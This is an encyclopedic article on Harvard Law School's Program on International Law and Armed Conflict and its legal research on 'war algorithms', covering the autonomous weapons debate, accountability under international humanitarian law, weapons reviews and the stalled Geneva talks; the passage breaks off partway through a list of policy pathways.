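# Harvard Law School's Program on International Law and Armed Conflict and its work on war algorithms

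## The program and the autonomous weapons debate before 2016

The Harvard Law School Program on International Law and Armed Conflict (HLS PILAC) is a research program in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its staff and student researchers study the international law that applies to war, including when states may use force, how they must fight and who is responsible for violations. Since 2016, part of their work has dealt with software and artificial intelligence in armed conflict. The program took up the subject while governments were arguing over autonomous weapon systems (AWS). An AWS is, roughly, a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. States have never agreed on a more exact definition, and by 2016 this lack of agreement was delaying most of the legal debate.

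### The program and its people

The program dates from 2014, according to Harvard Law School's *Naz K. Modirzadeh*, the faculty profile of its founding director. The University of Exeter's *Professor Schmitt receives position in new Harvard Law School program* (1 October 2014) likewise called the program "newly established" when it announced the international lawyer Michael Schmitt as the program's first fellow. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs provided seed money, according to HLS PILAC's *About PILAC*.

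HLS PILAC is small, with four people listed on its team page: the law professors Naz Modirzadeh and Gabriella Blum, the researcher Dustin Lewis, and Taha Wiheba. Law students work with them as research assistants, and six of the recent assistants started between September and December 2025. The program had no standing fellowship scheme when it last updated its *Contact* page, in August 2022.

Modirzadeh joined the law school as a lecturer in fall 2014 and became a professor of practice in May 2016. Harvard Law School said at the time that she directed PILAC overall, in collaboration with a faculty director. Earlier, she had led a Harvard project on counterterrorism rules and humanitarian aid, and before that she had worked for Human Rights Watch. She remains PILAC's founding director and is now also interim vice dean for the law school's graduate program.

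Blum was already the Rita E. Hauser Professor of Human Rights and Humanitarian Law in 2016, and had headed PILAC with Modirzadeh since its launch. Blum came to Harvard in 2005 after seven years as a senior legal adviser in the Israeli military's international law department. As of July 2026, the Harvard Law School faculty profile *Gabriella Blum* still listed Blum as PILAC's faculty director. Lewis was the program's senior researcher in 2016. He is now its research director and, according to the SIPRI page *Dustin A. Lewis*, an associate senior researcher at SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict.

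PILAC does not advocate or take institutional positions on disputed questions, such as whether to ban autonomous weapons, though its contributors may hold views on them. It offers governments research in the form of reports, short primers and catalogs of what states have said and done, followed by briefings and closed workshops. Its workshop partners have included the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the US Naval War College. HLS PILAC's *Events and Activities* calls this approach "Research Diplomacy" and adds that talking to a state does not mean endorsing its policies.

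Most of the program's research has nothing to do with algorithms. An early 236-page report concerned doctors who treat wounded members of groups that governments regard as terrorist. Harvard Gazette's *Doctors in a hard place* (2015) describes some of the cases, including the prosecution of a Peruvian doctor who had cared for Shining Path guerrillas. Lewis (2015) wrote in *PILAC Report on Wartime Medical Care for Terrorists* that some of these prosecutions probably violate the treaties on the conduct of war, while in other instances states curtail medical care without any clear violation. The report "Indefinite War" followed in February 2017. According to Harvard Law School's summary, it concluded that international law gives too little guidance to tell when many armed conflicts have ended, which matters because the end of a war changes whom a state may detain or kill. In a later guide for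 governments, Lewis, Kapoor and Modirzadeh argued that counterterrorism aims increasingly prevail over humanitarian aid, partly because states misunderstand their own powers in relation to the UN Security Council. In the first two reports the program looked for the limits of the law, and it approached autonomous weapons in the same way.

The law school's International Human Rights Clinic, which is separate from the program, did campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons. The clinic has its own director and trains students through advocacy. Bonnie Docherty, who joined it in 2005, also worked as a senior researcher in the arms division of Human Rights Watch. The clinic's *Bonnie Docherty Launches Armed Conflict and Civilian Protection Initiative* describes students she supervised on work ranging from field research in Lebanon to lobbying at the UN, and credits her with making the case for a preemptive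 ban on "killer robots".

### What the law of war requires of an attack

Both groups work with international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict or the laws of war, which governs conduct in armed conflict. It binds every side, regardless of who started the fighting. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977 contain much of this law, and much of it also binds states as customary law.

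IHL permits more lethal force than peacetime law does. In peacetime, police may use lethal force only as a last resort, as Modirzadeh pointed out in *War or Peace*, a 2017 interview in Harvard Law Bulletin. In war, soldiers may kill enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat to them, and an attack that also kills civilians is not always unlawful. IHL limits this force mainly through three rules.

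Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to aim only at fighters and military objectives. When in doubt, they must presume that a person is a civilian. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions support these two rules by requiring attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the facts turn out to differ from what they expected.

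A commander might want to bomb a building where the enemy stores artillery shells, expecting the blast to kill three civilians who live next door. If the shells supply guns that are firing on the commander's troops, a reasonable commander might judge the three deaths tragic but not excessive. If the enemy has already withdrawn the guns and the shells are of little use to anyone, the same three deaths may well be excessive, and the attack unlawful. Only the military advantage differs between the two cases, and no formula converts lives into military advantage. The law judges the commander on what he or she could reasonably expect beforehand, so a good outcome does not excuse a reckless decision.

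Much of the argument over autonomous weapons is about who, or what, makes that judgment. At PILAC's launch, Just Security's *Welcome to Harvard Law School’s Program on International Law and Armed Conflict* listed the information that commanders need before they attack as one of the program's first research topics.

### The campaign and the Geneva meetings, 2012 to 2016

Two documents opened the public debate in November 2012. Ashton Carter, then US deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, which the Defense Department last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In *Losing Humanity* (2012), a 50-page report, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic called on governments to ban "fully autonomous weapons" before anyone built them.

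The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch coordinated, began in April 2013 with the same demand. A month later Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, presented objections to the technology and called for national moratoria. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 states agreed in November 2013 to hold a meeting of experts the following May.

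States met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty to which they can add protocols on particular weapons. They had added five, including one that bans permanently blinding lasers, and supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons hoped for a sixth. At informal meetings in Geneva in 2014, 2015 and April 2016, states exchanged views but negotiated no text. The last meeting produced a recommendation that the treaty's review conference, due that December, "may decide" to set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. An earlier group of that kind had led to the laser protocol.

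In July 2015, thousands of AI and robotics researchers and others endorsed an open letter warning of an arms race. They proposed a narrower ban than the campaign did, on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which would not cover defensive systems.

### The case for a ban and the case for existing law

Supporters of a ban believed that machines would never understand people well enough to make the judgments that IHL requires, such as whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer guarding his goats. If they were right, fully autonomous weapons could never comply with the law and would be unlawful in themselves. Soldiers also hold back for reasons not found in any treaty, such as pity. Harvard Law School's *IHRC report outlines concerns about killer robots*, a notice of the 2012 report, mentions both legal and non-legal checks on killing civilians that a machine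 would lack.

Campaigners also argued that autonomous weapons would make it harder to hold someone responsible for wrongful deaths. A court can try a soldier who shoots a civilian on purpose, but when a machine selects the wrong target, the commander may not have foreseen it and the programmer may have committed no crime. Many people also feared that governments would go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers were at risk. These were reasons to act before armies had bought the weapons and come to depend on them.

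The prediction that machines can never comply is the weakest part of this case. In the executive summary of its 2016 report on the subject, HLS PILAC observed that even leading scientists were unsure of the technology's limits. That March, AlphaGo had won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, although observers had thought computers were at least a decade away from beating a professional. The argument about who answers for an error is stronger, because it would still apply to a machine that seldom made one.

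Those who preferred existing law replied that the rules states had already written applied to every weapon. Shooting civilians with a rifle is illegal even without a treaty on rifles, and a commander who releases a weapon that cannot tell fighters from civilians where it will operate already breaks the rule of distinction. On this view a new treaty would add little, and states were unlikely to agree to one. American defense leaders had called autonomy in unmanned systems a "high priority" by 2013. In March 2016 the Dutch foreign and defense ministries affirmed that autonomous weapons would have a role if their forces were to remain advanced. Lawyers who held this view thought it would be better to regulate the technology and monitor its use. Because its parts are modular and serve many purposes, they argued, a broad ban might also block uses that protect people.

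The argument that existing law applies has its own weakness in enforcement. HLS PILAC judged that findings of responsibility against states or individuals are relatively rare in practice. The existing rules also rest on the assumption that a person makes the judgments they require. In 2016 it was unclear whether software could decide that harm would be excessive, or give a stranger the benefit of the doubt. If it could not, applying existing law might amount to a ban on many uses, and lawyers who made this argument would still have to say which ones.

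A government could hold both that IHL already limits these weapons and that a treaty should limit them further, so the "ban" and "regulate" positions were never as far apart as their labels suggested. HLS PILAC called the division overly simplistic and noted that a number of thoughtful contributors fitted neither side.

### Why the missing definition stalled both sides

People in the debate used the term AWS for very different machines, from an automated component of an existing weapon to a platform that could sense, learn and launch attacks by itself. Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate* (2014) was about weapons that would select and fire on targets "without meaningful human involvement", which it said did not yet exist. Under a broader definition, autonomous weapons had existed for decades. CNAS (2021), a Washington research organization, traces American weapons with autonomous functions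 back to the "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo of the Second World War that homed in on sound. Ships, and later land forces, had also relied for decades on systems that identify and intercept incoming missiles.

A treaty banning autonomous weapons would have to define them, which was difficult in practice. If the definition was broad enough to include the homing torpedo, it would also cover missile defenses that navies already depended on, and the states that operated them would refuse to sign. Narrowing it to exclude those defenses might leave only machines that nobody had built, and a state could then field a weapon that fell just outside the definition.

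The lack of a definition also hurt the other camp, though less visibly. A lawyer assessing a weapon needs to know what kind of thing it is, but usually not its engineering in detail, because the first task is to find the relevant rule and apply it to the circumstances. A guided missile, a sentry turret and a learning system that chooses its own targets raise different questions about what a commander can foresee. HLS PILAC concluded that a general legal analysis could not proceed without that classification. Delegates had not even settled whether to discuss only weapons. Some of the same technology could be used to transport or guard detainees, provide medical care or help deliver aid.

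States that could not agree on how to define an autonomous weapon might still agree on what people must do, and "meaningful human control" seemed to offer a way to do that. About two dozen states had endorsed the idea by the April 2016 meeting, without settling what it meant. It could mean that a person approves each strike. It could also mean control in the "wider loop" of an operation, where people choose the area, the time and the type of target, and the weapon carries out the attack within those limits. A homing torpedo does not meet the first standard but could meet the second. Others spoke of "meaningful state control", or of the American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment". "Meaningful human control" probably appealed to states partly because it was open enough for them to endorse while disagreeing about almost any particular weapon.

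Another obstacle was that states were unwilling to share what they knew about secret technology and could not tell who would gain most from it or for how long. A government that expected to gain had little reason to agree quickly to a definition that might bind it. The disagreement over definitions continued after 2016. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found that official definitions stress different aspects of the weapons and so lead to different remedies. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, sets out separate working definitions from the Netherlands, France, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the ICRC. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that there was still no internationally agreed definition.

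In August 2016, four months before the review conference, Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh (2016) proposed in *War-Algorithm Accountability* setting aside the argument over autonomous weapons and starting with the algorithm.

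## The 2016 report and its reception

Lewis and colleagues published the report on August 31, 2016. They observed that people increasingly exercise power through algorithms, which are sets of steps for solving a problem or reaching a decision. Banks use them to rate borrowers, employers use them to screen job applicants, and armed forces also exercise power through them. They wanted to know who must answer for the results in war, without first having to settle what "autonomous" means.

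### The definition and three test cases

A war algorithm is an algorithm that is expressed in computer code, takes effect through a constructed system, and can operate in relation to armed conflict.

The second condition requires a built machine or platform. HLS PILAC gave turrets, missile systems and vehicles as examples, with or without a crew. In *War algorithms and international law*, an interview for PHAP, an association of humanitarian professionals, Lewis said that the phrase "constructed system" let HLS PILAC avoid arguing about what counts as a robot. He also said, in Inverse's *War Algorithms Will Save Lives Unless They Kill Us All*, that the platform must be able to gather information and help make a choice that comes at least partly from the algorithm. The third condition concerns what the code can do, whatever its designers intended. Navigation software for a delivery drone could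 therefore qualify if an army could use it in war.

The software of the Phalanx, a gun that defends American warships against missiles, clearly meets all three conditions for a war algorithm. The gun itself is the constructed system. Christopher Ford, a military professor at the US Naval War College, told Inverse that the Phalanx could engage four or five missiles in half a second without an operator looking at each one.

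A program that scores detainees for the risk they would pose if released is harder to classify. It is code, and a military prison can use it during a war. The program clearly qualifies if the computer also assigns each detainee to a cell block according to the score, because the computer then carries out the choice itself. The case is less clear if an officer reads the score and then decides. The report focuses on systems that could help "make and effectuate" a choice without further human intervention, which suggests that this second use falls outside the definition. Lewis's description to Inverse would include it. The broader reading fits better with the report's aim of looking beyond weapons, but the report's wording does not settle the question.

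A printed checklist that a guard scores by hand is not a war algorithm, even if it has the same questions and points as the detainee program, because it involves no code or machine. The guard may also notice that a question makes no sense for a particular detainee, and if the guard ignores the problem, an investigator can later ask why.

### Why the authors looked beyond weapons

Companies and universities often develop this technology before armies do, and much of it has both military and civilian uses. Self-driving cars are one example in the report. The four laser sensors on one research car could together capture 2.5 million points per second, and an army could use similar equipment to guide an ambulance, a supply truck or an armed vehicle. Because the parts are modular, a rule that covered only weapons would not apply to a component until someone put it in a weapon.

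Lewis told PHAP that algorithms might soon help armies with tasks other than attack, such as guarding detainees, delivering aid and controlling crowds in occupied territory. *Accountability for Algorithmic Autonomy in War* (Blum, Lewis and Modirzadeh, 2016) cited five goals that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, had recently set for autonomous technology. Only one, overwhelming an enemy with swarms of cheap machines, looked much like the weapons that delegates were discussing in Geneva. The others were to generate strategic options from social media and other data, detect intrusions into networks of commercial sensors, protect military vehicles from cyberattack, and plan air operations continuously.

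The authors were most concerned about software that learns from data, because even its programmers may struggle to anticipate or explain what it does. HLS PILAC named four legal concepts that such software seems to challenge:

- Attribution connects conduct to a state. This is harder when a system's behavior depends on a contractor's training data and an ally's sensors as well as on the soldiers who switched it on.
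- Control is doubtful if a system acts faster than its operator can follow.
- Foreseeability suffers because new data may change how a learning system behaves.
- Reconstructability is the ability to work out afterwards why something happened. A system's records may show which target it selected without showing the reason.

### Three routes to accountability

The report defines accountability as a duty to answer for the power one exercises over the design, development or use of a war algorithm. States, armed groups, companies, politicians, lawyers and programmers can all hold such power. The report adapts its three routes to accountability from an International Law Association committee's work on the accountability of international organizations.

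An invented case helps show how the routes work. An army sends an armed drone to search a road for mobile rocket launchers. The commander chooses the area and the hours, and the drone's software selects the targets. The army retrained the software on new images a week earlier. The software misidentifies a truck carrying irrigation pipes as a launcher, and the drone destroys the truck, killing three farmers.

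State responsibility is the set of rules for determining when a state has broken international law and what it then owes. A lawyer has to identify the relevant rule, show that someone breached it, attribute the breach to the state, consider any excuse and work out the remedy. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) traces the basic principle, that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, to a 2001 UN General Assembly resolution. It cites the 2017 report of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons as support for applying the principle to acts that involve AI.

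Attribution is easy in the drone case because a state answers for its armed forces. It would be harder if a private company or an allied armed group had operated the drone. A breach is harder to show than attribution. If the army had tested the retrained software thoroughly and had good reason to trust it, its lawyers could argue that the mistake was reasonable and broke no rule. The families would have a much stronger claim that the army failed to take feasible precautions if it had skipped the tests.

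Even families with a strong claim may get nothing, since few courts can make a state pay for what it does in war. PILAC noted that states had recently failed to build the political support for a new forum on compliance with international humanitarian law, and took this as a sign that they did not want closer scrutiny of their conduct.

Individual criminal responsibility is a person's liability for international crimes such as war crimes. Before a court can convict and sentence someone, it must have jurisdiction, and the prosecutor must prove the crime and overcome any justification or excuse. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin 2022) sets out how wrongful acts by states, violations of international humanitarian law (IHL) and war crimes relate to one another. A state can violate IHL without anyone having committed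 a war crime.

War crimes usually require intent or knowledge. In the drone case, the commander meant to destroy a launcher and the programmers meant to improve the software, and nobody intended to kill farmers or knew that the drone would. Marta Bo calls this difficulty an "accountability gap" in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who had objected that the mistakes of autonomous weapons should be compared with those of people. Heller's comparison has some merit, because a pilot who honestly mistook the pipes for a launcher would probably escape conviction too. But the pilot might make that mistake only once, while every drone with the same software could repeat it.

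Prosecutors could also blame the wrong person. PILAC cited the researcher M.C. Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the human operator of an automated system takes the blame for its failure, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A drone's operator might be punished simply for being the person most directly involved in the strike. The Nuremberg tribunal held that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities", but this principle is little help in choosing among dozens of people who each contributed a small part.

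The report's third route is scrutiny governance, which covers monitoring, regulation and design rules that hold people answerable without requiring a finding of legal liability. Outside bodies might monitor a system, states might adopt a non-binding resolution, and engineers might agree on a code of conduct. Engineers can also build legal requirements into the technology, in particular by making algorithms as easy to audit as possible.

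An auditable drone might store the images it used, the version of its software and a record of who approved its release. Testers might then have discovered before the mission that the software confused pipes with launch tubes. After the strike, the army could ground the other drones without waiting for a trial. But an army can keep the records secret, and a company can sign a code of conduct and ignore it. Even a thorough audit would not punish anyone or compensate the families.

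### Criminal liability for AI recommendations in 2026

The drone in this example selects its own targets, like the weapons in most of the 2016 debate. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) study two decision-support systems, which recommend targets and leave the decision to people. The Israeli military has used both in Gaza. Gospel helps identify structures, and Lavender scores people from 1 to 100 on how closely they resemble members of Hamas. According to reports that Scharf and Bazzy cite, Lavender initially flagged as many as 37,000 men and had an error rate of up to 10 percent. Analysts often spent only about 20 seconds on each name, mainly checking that the person was male.

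Prosecution could be difficult even if a person had approved the attack. Suppose an officer had approved a recommendation to strike the truck. The officer intended the strike but believed the truck was a launcher, so the case would depend on whether relying on the software was a reasonable mistake. Recklessness or negligence is usually not enough for an international crime, and both are hard to prove against someone who followed a system meant to reduce human error. Prosecutors would also have to show who caused the deaths when several people and programs had contributed. If the software had changed since the strike, experts might be unable to reconstruct how it had worked.

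Scharf and Bazzy want judges to adapt two existing doctrines. The first is command responsibility, under which commanders can be liable if they should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Scharf and Bazzy would treat the software as a "digital subordinate". Commanders would have to ensure that it was properly designed and tested, monitor it, and stop it when necessary. Any discipline would fall on the people responsible for the software. Scharf and Bazzy would extend this kind of liability to developers, procurement officers and operators.

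The second doctrine is accessory liability, in which the software is a "digital co-perpetrator". People who knowingly relied on the software in ways that made unlawful attacks more likely could be accessories to the resulting crimes. This approach is modeled on the International Criminal Court's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel. Prosecutors had charged Katanga as a principal in an attack on the village of Bogoro, but the court convicted him as an accessory because he knowingly contributed to the crimes of the group that attacked it.

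Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, which would allow courts to convict people without proof of fault. They argue that it is unsuited to such serious crimes and would require a new treaty and an amendment to the court's statute. Some experts also fear that states would use the treaty negotiations to weaken the Geneva Conventions.

Scharf and Bazzy's own proposal has a weakness, because both doctrines normally depend on someone else's crime. Katanga, for example, assisted fighters who meant to kill. Software has no intent, as they accept, so if everyone involved made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for a commander to prevent or an accessory to assist. A judge would have to treat the software as if it were a guilty person, and criminal courts are generally reluctant to extend liability by analogy. The case for prosecution is strongest when a commander keeps using a system after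 learning that it often selects civilians, but the commander's own knowledge might then be enough to convict, without treating the software as a "digital subordinate".

### What the authors found

Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh looked for an emerging rule of customary law specific to autonomous weapon systems and found none, "at least not yet". Customary law develops when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Without such a rule, lawyers would have to apply more general rules from international humanitarian law, human rights law, international criminal law and other fields, including space law.

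PILAC concluded that international humanitarian law and international criminal law already addressed many of the concerns about autonomous weapons, but perhaps not all of them. It expected negotiations on new binding rules to be as frustrating as earlier efforts on cyber warfare. Because states and courts also seldom enforced the existing rules, it recommended pursuing less formal measures, such as codes of conduct and auditable design, alongside the traditional ones.

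They also listed four judgments in IHL that algorithms might not be able to make:

- whether there is doubt about a person's civilian status;
- whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive;
- whether an act would betray an enemy's confidence in the protection of the law, as when fighters pretend to surrender in order to launch an ambush;
- whether the necessities of war "imperatively" demand the destruction of civilian property.

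Better sensors would not be enough for any of these. Software might accurately estimate how many people are in a building, but someone still has to decide whether their deaths would be excessive. The program's later work on cognitive agency focuses more on what the law requires of people who use algorithms.

Much of the report is reference material. Blum and colleagues surveyed the policies of Switzerland, the Netherlands, France, the United States and the United Kingdom, which had considered or adopted some of the most elaborate definitions relevant to AWS. They also profiled more than three dozen weapons that commentators had called autonomous, and compiled a bibliography of over 400 sources. The appendices list and categorize what states said at the Geneva meetings of 2015 and 2016, which gave researchers a way to compare governments' statements when there were few agreed terms.

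### Reception and the objection to breadth

Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University, reviewed the report for Lawfare in October 2016 and called it "an important, original intervention". He noted that the report itself took up only about 100 of the document's 244 pages, and he suggested publishing the appendices separately because they were so useful. He was broadly sympathetic to the report's approach, but thought he probably disagreed with some of its ideas about accountability and how it used them to bridge the gap between humans and machines. He held back a more detailed critique, so his review did not test the main argument.

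The report also reached readers outside universities. Inverse explained the idea to a general audience through the example of a ship under missile attack, and PHAP held a briefing for humanitarian workers that November. Scholars have cited the report, but few seem to have adopted its central term, and direct criticism of the definition is scarce. Bo and colleagues wrote about "autonomous weapon systems" in 2022, and Scharf and Bazzy write about "decision support systems", although both works deal with accountability for the use of such technology. The term has lasted best at PILAC, where, according to Lewis and colleagues, a later project was called "War Algorithms 2.0".

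One reason may be that the definition covers almost any military software. Read literally, it includes the autopilot of a transport plane and perhaps a program that schedules fuel deliveries. Christopher Ford told Inverse that an algorithm "is just a computer program" and that armed forces had used algorithms for decades. He thought the interesting questions began with machine learning. The concerns raised in the report partly support him, since foreseeability and reconstructability are seldom a problem for a program that schedules deliveries by fixed rules.

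Lewis acknowledged in the same article that "war algorithm" was neither a legal nor a technical term of art. The authors proposed it as a way to frame technology that people should examine and consider regulating. A broad definition suits that purpose because an army cannot avoid scrutiny by saying that its system is not a weapon. Gospel and Lavender, for example, fall outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon because people approve the strikes, but both run on war algorithms under the broader reading of the 2016 definition. Scharf and Bazzy complain that UN expert groups have concentrated on fully autonomous weapons rather than on systems like these.

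The report's broad definition made it possible to study the technology without first settling the disagreements over autonomy and human control, but it is much less useful for writing a treaty. States would not agree to ban or restrict all war algorithms, so the delegates in Geneva would still have to specify which ones they meant, and that would take them back to the same disagreements.

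## Weapons reviews, the Geneva talks and the preconditions for lawful use, 2017 to 2022

In September 2018 the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative granted the program $280,000 over two years for Modirzadeh and Lewis to continue its research on war algorithms. The MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center had launched the initiative, a combined research effort and philanthropic fund, the year before. The initiative's director, Tim Hwang, announced the grant in *AI Initiative Supporting Independent Analysis on the Algorithms of War*.

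That was a small part of the fund. Harvard Law School reported initial donations of $27 million from the Knight Foundation, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and others. *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (Etulain, Barry and Horváth, 2022) gave the total as $26 million, of which about $23 million went to 39 grantees between 2017 and 2022.

The project that the Initiative paid for was almost certainly "International Legal and Policy Dimensions of War Algorithms: Enduring and Emerging Concerns", a two-year project that Lewis led, according to his author page on the ICRC blog. Hwang's announcement doesn't give the project's title or its start and end dates, but the length, subject and researcher match.

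Hwang thought discussion of AI and the laws of war had focused too much on robots and other machines used in attacks. The grant funded a comparison of how different countries design and deploy war algorithms, and research on how to test them against international law. According to HLS PILAC, Lewis presented the research at a security conference in Stockholm and met scholars in Moscow. In December 2018 the program held a workshop at Harvard with the ICRC and the US Naval War College. The workshop led to a series of blog posts on AI in armed conflict, including one by Lewis on the legal review of weapons.

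### Legal review of software that changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I of 1977 requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each government conducts its own reviews, and its conclusions do not bind other states. Lawyers still debate how far the duty extends. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) examines whether customary law also imposes it on states outside the protocol, and who must review what.

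A legal review of a rifle is fairly simple. The design is fixed, and the lawyer asks whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a specific target and whether its bullets cause unnecessary suffering. The soldier must judge later whether the law permits shooting a particular person. Software that selects targets takes over part of that judgment. Vestner and Rossi therefore argue in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* that reviewers must also check such systems against the rules on targeting. Their title is one of the few uses of PILAC's term outside the program.

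Software can also change after a lawyer has reviewed and approved it, when engineers retrain it on new images or the system adjusts itself in use. Netta Goussac asked in an April 2019 post for the ICRC blog how anyone could verify that an AI weapon was legal before using it. A reader who commented on the series suggested reviewing a weapon throughout its service life, because an update might make it "new" again under Article 36. An army that updates its software every week could hardly repeat the full review each time, so it would have to decide in advance which changes are large enough to require one.

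States also disagree about some of the rules a reviewer should apply, so two careful governments could review the same weapon and reach different conclusions. Lewis gave three examples in his post, which the ICRC published in March 2019. The United States does not accept that the protocol's rule on when civilians lose protection from attack reflects customary law in every detail. The United Kingdom was considering whether reviews must also take account of the stricter rules of human rights law. States were also divided over whether AI needed a new rule of its own.

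### The 16 elements, applied to one weapon

Lewis nevertheless thought that states needed robust reviews, and he listed 16 things that reviewers might assess. He did not rank or group them, but they fall roughly into four sets:

- Four concern human responsibility. Reviewers would check that people remain the legal agents, that conduct can still be attributed to a state and to individuals, that human intent and knowledge still count, and that only people make the value judgments in IHL.
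- Two concern later scrutiny: whether people can explain what the system did and whether they can reconstruct how it happened.
- Five concern the contents of the software, namely its proxies for legal categories, its representations of the world, its biases, the dependencies among its parts, and any "normative inversion" of a legal presumption.
- Five concern control during use. They are ongoing monitoring, thresholds for switching the system off or reviewing it again, a stop to its use if a critical safety feature degrades, limits on improvisation, and maintenance that anticipates failures.

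An invented example shows how some of these would work. An army wants to buy a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area and then dives onto a target. To find mortar crews, its software looks for people who carry long tubes and move in small groups near places where mortars have recently been fired.

The tube and the movement are proxies, because a camera cannot show whether someone is legally a fighter. Suppose that 1,000 people cross the area in a day and 20 of them belong to mortar crews. Software that classifies 95 percent of each group correctly will flag 19 crew members and 49 of the 980 civilians. Most of the people it flags would be civilians, even though the manufacturer could truthfully advertise 95 percent accuracy. A reviewer would need to know how many civilians are in the area as well as how the software performed in tests.

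Normative inversion is Lewis's term for software that in effect treats anyone as a lawful target, although the law presumes that a person is a civilian. The munition would do this if it attacked everyone near a launch site except people it recognized as protected, such as children or medics. A farmer carrying a pipe would then be a target by default. The reviewer can check for this by asking what the software does when a person's status is unclear. To comply with the presumption, it would have to refrain from attacking.

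The 2016 report had already raised concerns about whether a system's operation could be reconstructed afterward. Lewis now specified that the record should show what information the system received, how its parts interacted and who had put them into use, possibly in enough detail for a judge. Such a record is difficult to obtain from a weapon that destroys itself when it attacks, because the weapon would have to transmit its images and classifications before impact, and enemy jamming might block the transmission. A state could forbid attacks whenever the link is down, but this would somewhat reduce the weapon's military usefulness.

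Thresholds for deactivation or a new review address changes that occur after a weapon is approved. In winter, for example, heavy coats might change the heat signatures that the munition's sensor detects from people. The army could decide in advance to deactivate the weapon if it starts flagging far more people than it did in tests, and to have lawyers review it again after any retraining.

A reviewer cannot tell from the list when to reject a weapon. Lewis set no minimum standard for any of the 16 elements, and he said that including one did not mean the law already required states to consider it. A state could consider all 16, find the munition poor on half of them and still approve it. The list is probably more useful before the review, when engineers can still add a transmitter or change what the software does in doubtful cases.

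### The impasse in Geneva

The review conference of December 2016 set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met from November 13 to 17, 2017. On the opening day, Lewis spoke at a lunchtime side event that the Geneva Academy, a Swiss center for humanitarian law, organized with the Swiss foreign ministry. The event drew on a study by the academy and on PILAC's 2016 report, according to the academy's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017).

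The group ended that meeting by agreeing that IHL applies fully to all weapon systems and that states remain responsible for deploying them, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*. It made little further legal progress over the next three years. In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control. In November 2019 the parties to the CCW endorsed 11 guiding principles, one of which repeated that IHL applies fully. The parties also told the group to consider "aspects of the normative and operational framework" for the weapons, a vague phrase that could cover a treaty or many other measures.

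In *An Enduring Impasse on Autonomous Weapons*, published by Just Security in September 2020, Lewis traced the disagreement to at least two causes. First, states were still arguing over definitions, and now also over whether they had to settle them before doing anything else. Second, they disagreed about what existing law already required, and so about whether it was good enough.

He found that the United States, Russia and a few other states, including Australia and Israel, argued that existing law was mostly sufficient and that limited autonomy could help armies obey it. The American examples included munitions that destroy themselves before a civilian can come across them, and software that spots civilians in images. Russia argued that its highly autonomous systems reduced the risk of human error. It counted an operator's "ethical, religious or moral attitudes" among the sources of that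 risk, whereas campaigners for a ban had treated those attitudes as a protection for civilians.

Dozens of states wanted new law. They considered it unethical to let machines kill without sufficient human control, and doubted that anyone could verify the claimed benefits. A third group wanted more detailed discussions but no treaty yet. Some of its members feared that frustrated governments would negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the main military powers, leaving different states under different rules.

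Russia missed that month's session, its first absence since the group was created. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that delegates from 56 of the CCW's 125 parties took part. Chile's delegate said that "the bear that's not in the room needs to be in the room". The group worked by consensus, so any member could block a decision, and the others had reason to worry that Russia might later reject whatever they agreed.

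Lewis probably gave the consensus rule too little weight. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that by the session of September and October 2021, most participating states wanted a binding instrument and only a minority thought existing law was sufficient. Under majority voting, the states that wanted an instrument could have begun negotiations. Instead, the review conference that December extended the group's discussions into 2022 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

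### Three things states could do without a treaty

The project's main policy paper, *Three Pathways to Secure Greater Respect for International Law concerning War Algorithms* (Lewis, 2020), appeared in December 2020. In it, Lewis again pointed out that governments rarely looked beyond weapons, for example to missions at sea or legal advice. SIPRI later described a similar concern among some people that the Geneva talks should also cover decision-support systems.

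The 2016 report had described ways to hold people accountable. Lewis now proposed three "pathways" that states, international organizations and armed groups could follow while the treaty debate continued:

- They can form positions on the main legal questions and state them publicly. The United Kingdom, for example, could announce whether its weapons reviews take account of human rights law.
- They can govern their own conduct. An army might refuse to use software that its own lawyers cannot examine.
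- They can act on the conduct of others, perhaps by selling targeting software only to buyers who agree to keep records of its use.

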